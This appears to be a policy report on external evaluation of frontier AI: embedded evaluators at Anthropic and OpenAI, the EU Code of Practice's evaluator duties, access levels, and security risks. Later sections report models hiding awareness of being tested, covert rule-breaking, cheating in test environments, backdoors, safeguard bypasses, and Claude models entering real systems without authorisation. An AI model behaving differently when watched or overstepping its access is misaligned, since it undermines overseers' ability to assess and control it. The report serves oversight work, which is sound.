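| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's, by Anthropic's description | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
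| Company's control over the report | Can require redactions but cannot veto | Can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |

Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Security checks are reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models. An open-ended right of approval would be more worrying, because a company could use it to keep out its sharpest critics.

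The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If Transluce finds that this model lies to its users and a released one doesn't, the public will hear only about the released one. The new terms are stricter on this point than the old ones. The Hugging Face incident mostly involved an internal model, and METR was able to write about that model in August.

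Conversations with staff are also difficult to use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI. If an engineer tells one of them that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These rules protect against rumours and give the company some reason to answer, but they will work poorly for events that left no record.

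OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Its September principles for outside assessors had already included time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense when a report would reveal a weakness that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify when the finding is about the company's conduct, such as a skipped test.

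Under one of the better terms, Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. At least one group with some authority over OpenAI will therefore see the evidence that the public can't. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, and it will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

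### How far the access falls short

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

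Apollo's team can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee worried about a safety shortcut would therefore have to raise it with OpenAI involved. This will discourage the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. Von Arx made the related point that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. A document request only works if the evaluator knows the document might exist.

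OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides may be right, since the assessors will see a good deal that no outsider has seen before, but their access still falls well short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view and hopes the pilots will lead to the fuller access.

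The first reports will be a better test of the programme than the announcement. Transluce's access was due to begin in early December, and Apollo's four months of access run into 2027.

### What bank examiners can do by law

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, government supervisors who work inside large banks. Amodei cited the same precedent in September. The comparison is fair about where the evaluators work but misleading about their power.

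In the United States, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, have a legal right to examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find unsafe practices, the agency can order the bank to stop, fine it, or remove the executives responsible. The bank pays for its supervision through compulsory fees that the agency sets. The bank can't pick its examiners, shorten their visit or refuse to hand over a file.

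METR cannot do any of this at Anthropic. It can ask for a document and, if Anthropic refuses, tell the public that it asked. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous even for internal use, Anthropic could keep using it. The embedded programmes began as voluntary promises, though some states are now writing laws that require audits.

Anthropic could presumably withdraw its promise as well. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the ban on vetoes answers some of the criticism, but not this part. The problem is milder at OpenAI, where the Apollo and Transluce pilots will expire. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first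 report while it negotiates access for its second.

Evaluators have more freedom to publish their findings than bank examiners do. In the United States, bank examination reports and ratings are confidential, and the public usually learns of a problem only if the agency takes formal action. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic even if Anthropic dislikes them. A bank agency can issue an order based on a confidential finding, but METR has almost no power besides publicity. Redaction therefore does much more damage here than it would in banking, since an evaluator's finding may lead to nothing if it stays secret.

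### The risk of growing too close

Banking also shows that supervisors who work in the same building as the people they supervise can come to share their interests, a problem known as capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks. Staff he interviewed in 2009 described colleagues who deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up. One reported seeing signs of capture within three weeks of starting the job.

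Even a large team of on-site examiners can miss serious problems. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades made in London while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had roughly 65 full-time examiners at the bank. METR's six people at Anthropic have a narrower job than bank examiners, but they could easily miss something in a part of the company where nobody thought to look.

The statistical evidence gives less reason to worry about closeness itself. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. But the researchers found no support for the claim that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State supervisors' concern for the local economy and, to some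 extent, their thinner resources explained the gap better.

AI evaluators have more personal ties to their hosts than most examiners do. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. Rules that strict would be hard to apply in such a small field, because the people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have often worked, studied or lived with the people who build them.

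None of this visibly softened METR's November report, which challenged Anthropic on an important threshold. But one report from the first few months is weak evidence, since capture usually sets in gradually and a new evaluator has a strong reason to prove its independence. For now, the gain in knowledge looks worth the risk. Without METR's team, the public would probably know only what Anthropic chooses to publish, since a tougher inspector is unlikely to get the same access.

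The companies could reduce the risk fairly easily. OpenAI's protocols already provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually restrict how soon someone may move between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. American law similarly makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before joining a bank they supervised. Rotating evaluators would also help. Agarwal and colleagues could detect lenient supervisors only because two different agencies examined the same bank. OpenAI has four assessors, but each covers a different subject, so nobody will be able to compare their verdicts in the same way.

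Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises a more basic worry than capture. Apollo warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. A tough, well-informed team could stay independent for years and still not affect which models the company trains or uses.

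## The European Union's Code of Practice and its duty to use outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators access voluntarily. Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. A provider is the company that puts a model on the EU market, usually its developer. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a Code of Practice on how to meet this requirement. The Code calls for outside evaluators for most new frontier models.

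### Which models the rules cover

The duty applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Act's definition. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

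That is hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, or basic computer calculations. The experts who drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

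The Code is voluntary. A provider that signs it can show compliance with the Act by following it, but following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The European Commission says this route reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. By September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

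Companies that haven't signed the Code must still obey the Act if their models qualify, but they have to show that they comply in some other way. Since the detailed rules on outside evaluators are in the Code, a company like Meta could argue that its internal testing is enough. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, would probably disagree. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls outside evaluators "a key element" of assessing systemic risk under the Act.

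### The duty and its two exceptions

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The assessment has to cover four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers

The provider must add any other systemic risks it identifies. It runs its own tests for each risk and, unless one of two exceptions applies, must also have qualified, independent outsiders run tests.

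The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. The new model must meet three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. Its scores on quick, up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The provider must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

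The second exception covers a provider that looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. The provider must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint one, it can go ahead without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

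The duty to use outside evaluators is tied to release. During development, a provider can rely on lighter tests, such as automated ones, that involve no outsiders. A company may therefore never need an outside evaluator for a model it never releases. This gap is serious because the Hugging Face break-in mostly involved an internal OpenAI model.

### Who counts as qualified and independent

An evaluator needs significant expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, and proper information security. It must also agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs to see them. Samwald and colleagues suggest judging a testing team's expertise by a relevant PhD or equivalent research, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in the field.

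Independence means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, and being free to reach conclusions without its control. The Code has no rule about who pays the evaluator and sets no threshold for financial dependence. One modest fee probably doesn't make an evaluator dependent, but a contract worth half its income surely would.

In July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The experts asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office published its response in October but said its views might change.

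The more evaluators the AI Office rules out with a strict scoring system, the easier it becomes for a provider to say that it couldn't find one. This could matter quite a lot because there are so few capable evaluators to begin with.

### Access, time and resources

Outside evaluators must get "adequate" access, information, time and resources, by the same standards as the provider's own testing teams. Samwald and colleagues list what this can include:

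- **Access:** the model's internal activity, the raw scores behind its choice of words, its reasoning traces, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model.
- **Information:** the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.
- **Time:** at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.
- **Resources:** enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers to find bugs or refusals that lower the scores.

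Much of this list goes beyond what evaluators were getting under voluntary agreements. While the Code was still in draft, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* for outside tests of models' internals, with security safeguards. But providers have to offer the deeper kinds of access only "as appropriate", a phrase that researchers have since tried to define technically.

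The provider may not store or analyse an evaluator's test questions and the model's answers without permission. This guards against contamination.

The provider must report on all of this to the AI Office in a Model Report, including what access the outside evaluators got, why the provider chose them, and whether their findings influenced the decision to release the model. Evaluators can also send details of their access directly to the AI Office, so the regulator should find out if an evaluator had only a week to test the model.

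The Model Report must include any available reports from evaluators, but only as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The public gets at most a summary, which doesn't have to mention outside evaluators. The Code gives evaluators who work before a model's release no right to publish their findings.

### Research after release

The rules for research after release are stronger on this point. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning traces, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and they may not train their models on the tests without permission.

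Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators in court or by technical means such as closing an account. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public, or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

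This is close to the safe harbour that researchers have been asking for, but it seems to protect only evaluators whom the company has accepted. Someone who tests a model uninvited through an ordinary account may still be unprotected. A provider also doesn't have to offer this access for any risk where its model is "similarly safe".

### A worked example

Suppose a signatory is about to release a new flagship model and already has an older model on the market that went through the full process.

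Its first step is to check whether the rules apply. Training took 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the threshold, so they presumably do.

Next, it compares the two models on each of the four risks. The new model scores well above the old one on hacking, biology and working alone for long periods, so the company can't use the first exception for cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. The two models score the same on persuasion, but only the new one can make phone calls in a lifelike voice. Somebody could use it to make thousands of personalised calls before an election. That is a materially different way to cause harm, so the exception doesn't apply to manipulation either. Without the voice feature, the company could probably have skipped outside testing for that risk.

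The company then opens a public call for 20 business days. It finds qualified evaluators for three of the risks, but none are available to test for loss of control, so it can use the second exception for that risk. If its own tests put the model only just within its safety limit, the extra uncertainty from having no outside evaluation might make the risk unacceptable, and the company would have to add safeguards or hold the model back.

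The evaluators who accepted get 20 business days. With the call, that makes 40 business days, or eight weeks, not counting time for contracts, so a company that starts looking a month before launch is starting too late.

Finally, the company writes its Model Report, where it must justify using an exception "if no independent external evaluator was involved" in testing. This wording is a little loose. Read literally, it wouldn't require a company that hired outside evaluators for three of four risks to explain why it hired none for the fourth. The AI Office would presumably ask anyway, since signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose.

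A company can also submit its full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. The interim report must explain the decision to release the model, but it doesn't need to include the evaluators' reports or the reasons for not using evaluators. The model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees either.

### Could the exceptions swallow the rule?

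The "similarly safe" exception probably won't let a company release a flagship without outside testing, because companies release a new flagship when it scores higher than the last one. The exception will mostly cover smaller and cheaper versions of existing models. That seems reasonable, as evaluators are scarce and testing every variant would waste their time.

One weakness of this comparison is that the reference model does not need to have had any outside testing itself. Any model released before the Code was published in July 2025 qualifies if the provider has enough information about it and there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The benchmarks may also be saturated, as the public biology tests were, in which case they would not show a real increase in danger.

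Small increases could also add up. If each of ten releases scored 2% higher than the one before, the last would score about 22% higher than the original. A provider that compared each model only with the previous one might call every step minor. Samwald and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a safety margin and barring any material increase in risk, but the provider is the first to judge both.

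The exception for a failed search is easier to abuse. The Code doesn't set a minimum fee or limit the confidentiality terms a provider may offer. A provider could offer terms that good evaluators would refuse, wait 20 business days, and report that nobody suitable had come forward. The AI Office could challenge this as a sham, but it would have to examine the terms closely.

The word "adequate" probably worries me less than either exception on paper and more in practice.

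A company can appoint a well-qualified evaluator and allow it a week of black-box access without needing an exception. Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

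### The Commission's own power to evaluate

Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. It can do so to check compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

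The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026. The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code, and the infrastructure it runs on, including every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider can't watch the test.

When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but has no veto.

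| | Before release, under the Code | After release, under the Code | Under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The provider | The provider, by published criteria | The Commission |
| Access | "Adequate", including internals where appropriate | Public version, reasoning traces and the version with fewest safeguards | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to employee-level access |
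| Publication | Depends on the contract | Normally delayed by 30 business days at most | Experts must keep sensitive information confidential |
| After a bad result | The provider decides whether the risk is acceptable | The provider reviews its assessment | The Commission can require fixes or restrict the model |

These powers are much closer to a bank examiner's than anything METR has at Anthropic. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily block a release if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage. But Article 92 is for investigations, while the Code is meant to give every new model an outside evaluation.

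### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers had a year to comply before the Commission could enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and access, require providers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Providers have longer to comply for models already on the market before 2 August 2025.

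The amendments of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change this timetable. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and added new bans on sexual imagery made without consent. The Commission's updated text of Article 92 shows no amendments, and the Code is a separate document.

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if these fail. Its small staff may be one reason. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

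The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The certification company Nemko, summarising press coverage, says the AI Office asked about the access companies offer to outside evaluators. The answers could help the Office decide what "adequate" means.

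In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had also questioned companies about "external evaluation". Bot Mutiny relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

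Little public evidence shows how signatories have applied the duty. Model Reports go to the AI Office, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has used an exception. The known testing periods are not encouraging, because METR, SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute have all tested frontier models in fewer than 20 business days since the duty began. The UK institute had only three business days for Claude Opus 4.6.

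These figures don't prove a breach. The 20 days are an example, and they cover designing the tests and analysing the results as well as running them. SecureBio had its tests ready in advance, and other evaluators may have had longer. Still, if three days with a frontier model counts as adequate, the duty requires little.

The AI Office is considering whether evaluators should work inside companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invited experts to a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The workshop's questions include who could grade the evaluators, whether they should see models that companies use only internally, and on what grounds a company could redact or delay their reports. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting the EU's own safety teams inside frontier AI companies.

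## How much an outside evaluator needs to see

The EU's Code promises evaluators "adequate" access, while voluntary programmes provide whatever the company agrees to. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three Access Levels for dangerous-capability evaluations, AL1 to AL3, to make such promises more precise. Each level specifies what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

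### Model access, information and time

Deeper model access changes what evaluators can measure. Grey-box access, for example, includes word probabilities. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question about toxins. An evaluator who asks 20 times and counts the right answers will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can read the 30% from a single reply. Reading the probabilities works less well when the model reasons at length first, because its reasoning may differ on each attempt.

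Charnock and colleagues divide information into four kinds: the training data, the deployment set-up (such as the system prompt and tools), the company's own test results, and its safeguards. A company can disclose each in more or less detail. For example, it might only confirm that its test results don't contradict the evaluator's, or it might also describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports and transcripts. With the transcripts, an evaluator could discover that a reassuring score came from a badly designed test.

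In one to three weeks, evaluators can often do little more than run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. With 20 business days or more, they can design tests for the particular model, fix bugs and repeat runs. But a long testing period can delay the release, and the company may keep changing the model, so that the version it releases differs from the one the evaluator tested.

The three dimensions affect each other. A thousand pages of documents are of little use to an evaluator who has only four days. Access to word probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, since the evaluator needs fewer repeated runs. It is harder to make up for being unable to look inside the model. Even with the full training data, an evaluator without that access could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave.

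### What each level contains

Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, versions from different stages of training, a helpful-only version, reasoning traces, safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Internal activity, custom training methods, direct access to the filters |
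| Information | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, how the filters work and perform | Tool and run-time settings, detailed descriptions of internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
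| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |
| What the evaluator can conclude | Whether the model has obvious dangerous capabilities or weaknesses | How far capabilities and safeguards hold up under further training and targeted attacks | Where the limits of capability probably lie, and whether the company's records support its claims |

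AL1 is supposed to be the minimum for a frontier model, but many evaluators have had less access than it requires. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 business days, which would be too short to meet AL1.

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. OpenAI has previously let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data and see word probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes details of how their safety filters work. These examples show that companies can offer the individual parts of AL2, but not that any evaluator has received all of them together. The proposal relies on public information, so it may miss access that companies gave privately.

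A single level can hide differences in what an evaluator receives, because a company may provide plenty of one thing, such as model access, and little of another, such as time. An evaluator with fine-tuning access, no internal test results and eight days doesn't fit any of the three levels. Published reports would be clearer if they listed model access, information and time separately, and used a level as shorthand only when all of these matched it.

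### One evaluation at three levels

Imagine that an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help someone take over the control software of a water-treatment plant. The evaluator builds a simulated plant and sets 50 hacking tasks. (All the scores in this example are invented.)

Through an ordinary account, the model completes 4 tasks, refuses 30 and fails 16. Reporting a score of 8% would be badly misleading, since the model never attempted most of the tasks. Rate limits might also prevent the evaluator from repeating the test often enough to get a reliable result.

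At AL1, the evaluator gets a helpful-only version of the model, which no longer refuses, but the score rises only to 11 because many answers break off halfway. The evaluator knows from the list of safeguards that a separate filter is cutting them off and turns it off, which raises the score to 19. Without the list, an evaluator might conclude that the model gets stuck. SecureBio had the opposite problem with GPT-5.5. OpenAI turned off the filter, but the model itself kept refusing.

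The evaluator can now say that the model can complete at least 19 of the tasks, but not how many more it could complete with a determined attacker's help. At AL2, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on solved exercises involving other kinds of software, and the model then completes 31 of the original 50 tasks. Without fine-tuning, the evaluator would have undercounted the tasks the model can complete by more than a third. The exercises must not overlap with the test, because that would contaminate it. The result matters most if customers will be able to fine-tune the model.

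AL2 also improves the test of the safeguards. At AL1, the evaluator tries 200 disguised requests against the public version, and all of them fail, which makes the filter look much stronger than it is. At AL2, the evaluator can see from the filter's responses that it caught only 120 and that the model itself refused the other 80. Anyone who trained the model to stop refusing would therefore get those 80 past the filter.

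At AL3, the evaluator examines the model's internal activity and finds signs that the model recognised the simulated plant as a test in many of the failed runs. When the evaluator suppresses those signals, the model completes 36 tasks. This roughly agrees with a similar test described in the company's internal reports, in which its own staff reached 34. The evaluator now has evidence that the model may have been holding back, but 36 is only a lower bound on the number of tasks it can complete.

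### From unlucky questions to staged answers

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient, mainly because they worried that evaluators would ask the wrong questions. For example, a model with a backdoor might write safe code unless the request mentions a particular date, and a tester who never types that date will see nothing wrong. White-box methods can search more systematically by calculating which changes to the input would make a given behaviour more likely.

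They also warned that testers who see only outputs may misidentify the cause of what they observe. Suppose a chatbot refuses every question containing the word "pathogen". The tester might conclude that the model has learned to avoid dangerous biology, when in fact a crude filter is reacting to the word.

Most of the evidence for white-box testing came from models whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues report that it has been especially useful for finding harmful behaviour and vulnerabilities in these models, but that as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model.

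Evaluation awareness has since added a more troubling argument for deeper access, because even a well-chosen question can get an answer that the model gives only when it detects a likely test. Apollo Research focuses on this problem in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes AI auditing. The paper distinguishes "verbalised" awareness, which appears in the model's reasoning trace, from "unverbalised" awareness, which doesn't. An evaluator can look for the first kind by reading the traces, but finding the second requires some view of the model's internal activity.

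Apollo also cites evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In a project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of the model o3 and measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed its remarks about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers directly changed the remarks, this is much better evidence of an effect than a correlation between suspicion and good behaviour.

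### How often models suspect a test

Models have become better at recognising tests and, in some cases, less likely to mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute (AISI) figures for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who relied on these disclosures would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

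Anthropic's interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something people can read, also detected unstated suspicion of being tested. They found it in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing of the company's Mythos Preview model, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Apollo Research quotes a lower figure for the same model, with unverbalised awareness at 6.5% and verbalised awareness at 0.8%. The figures may come from different tests or methods, but both suggest that reading the traces alone misses most of the awareness.

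Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

On 2 December 2026, AISI warned that models were becoming harder to oversee. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

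That figure makes the results harder to interpret. When a model suspects a test in half its runs, an evaluator can compare those runs with the other half, but at 96% there are almost no runs without that suspicion left to compare. The figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results were false, because a model can consider the possibility of a test, reject it and carry on as usual, or conclude that it is being tested and behave no differently.

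*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a measure from Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 system card that counts a transcript only if internal readings connect the model's awareness of being evaluated to a choice it made. By that measure, awareness influenced the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because readers need that estimate to know how much to discount the audit's result.

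### Does this require white-box access?

Apollo Research asks that outside evaluators get, as a minimum, raw reasoning traces, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and a view of the model's internal activity. If a company has a way to suppress its model's awareness of tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to use it too. More broadly, it asks for access equivalent to whatever the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

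The case for the second request is strong. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. If the company needed this method to judge its own model, an outside evaluator without it runs a weaker test. Anthropic could offer the method through an interface without handing over the weights.

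Some of the best evidence, however, came without white-box access. The researchers in the o3 experiment edited the model's written reasoning and did not need to read its internal activity. An even simpler method is to tell a model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

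Adding a line that tells a model it is being tested can reveal that it behaves better when told. An evaluator can't rely on a line saying the situation is real, because a model that suspects a test may not believe it. Editing the model's reasoning removes the suspicion written there, but unwritten suspicion may remain. Suppressing the internal signals of that suspicion is probably the best method available for removing it.

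White-box results also need checking, because suppressing a signal may damage other parts of the model's behaviour. An evaluator should therefore suppress some unrelated signals as well and see whether the model misbehaves just as much. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an obvious interest in getting better access, but its request for parity doesn't depend on trusting Apollo, because the developer's own practice sets the standard.

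Deeper access is most clearly worthwhile when the evaluator wants to rule out deception or deliberate underperformance. For a simpler question, such as whether a model can already complete a dangerous task, the evaluator may need just a helpful-only version of the model and enough time.

### What could leak

Giving evaluators more access increases what they could lose or steal. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, sets out these risks. They consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from frontier companies. Google supported the project.

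Their framework compares kinds of access with the harms each could make easier. A "high" rating means that the attack would be much harder without that kind of access. These are some of the ratings:

| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | – | Medium | High |
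| Internals, with power to change them | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

Even black-box access carries some risk, since someone can copy part of a model's ability by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training another model on them. Hurel and colleagues also rate sharing training data as a high risk to trade secrets, because competitors can learn from it how the company built the model.

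The best example of a leak involving outside researchers is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta distributed the model to approved researchers without adequately restricting access to its weights, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A company can't get a model back after such a leak. This is a good reason not to send evaluators a copy of the weights, but a weaker reason to stop them from examining a model on the company's own servers.

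Hazardous findings can leak even if the model's weights don't. An evaluator who has spent a month getting past a biological-weapons filter will have a list of prompts that work and possibly some dangerous answers. These could be more useful to a criminal than the weights, which take a lot of expensive hardware to run.

There is little evidence on how often evaluators cause leaks. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they list are theoretical, that not all of their examples involve evaluators, and that companies disclose few incidents. They call their severity ratings indicative. Their framework is a sensible checklist for deciding what to protect, but companies can't use it to estimate how likely a breach is.

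Hurel and colleagues also concentrate on people who misuse or mishandle access, and leave out the danger of models misbehaving by themselves. That danger became obvious a few months later, in September, when Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One outside partner had built all four evaluations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

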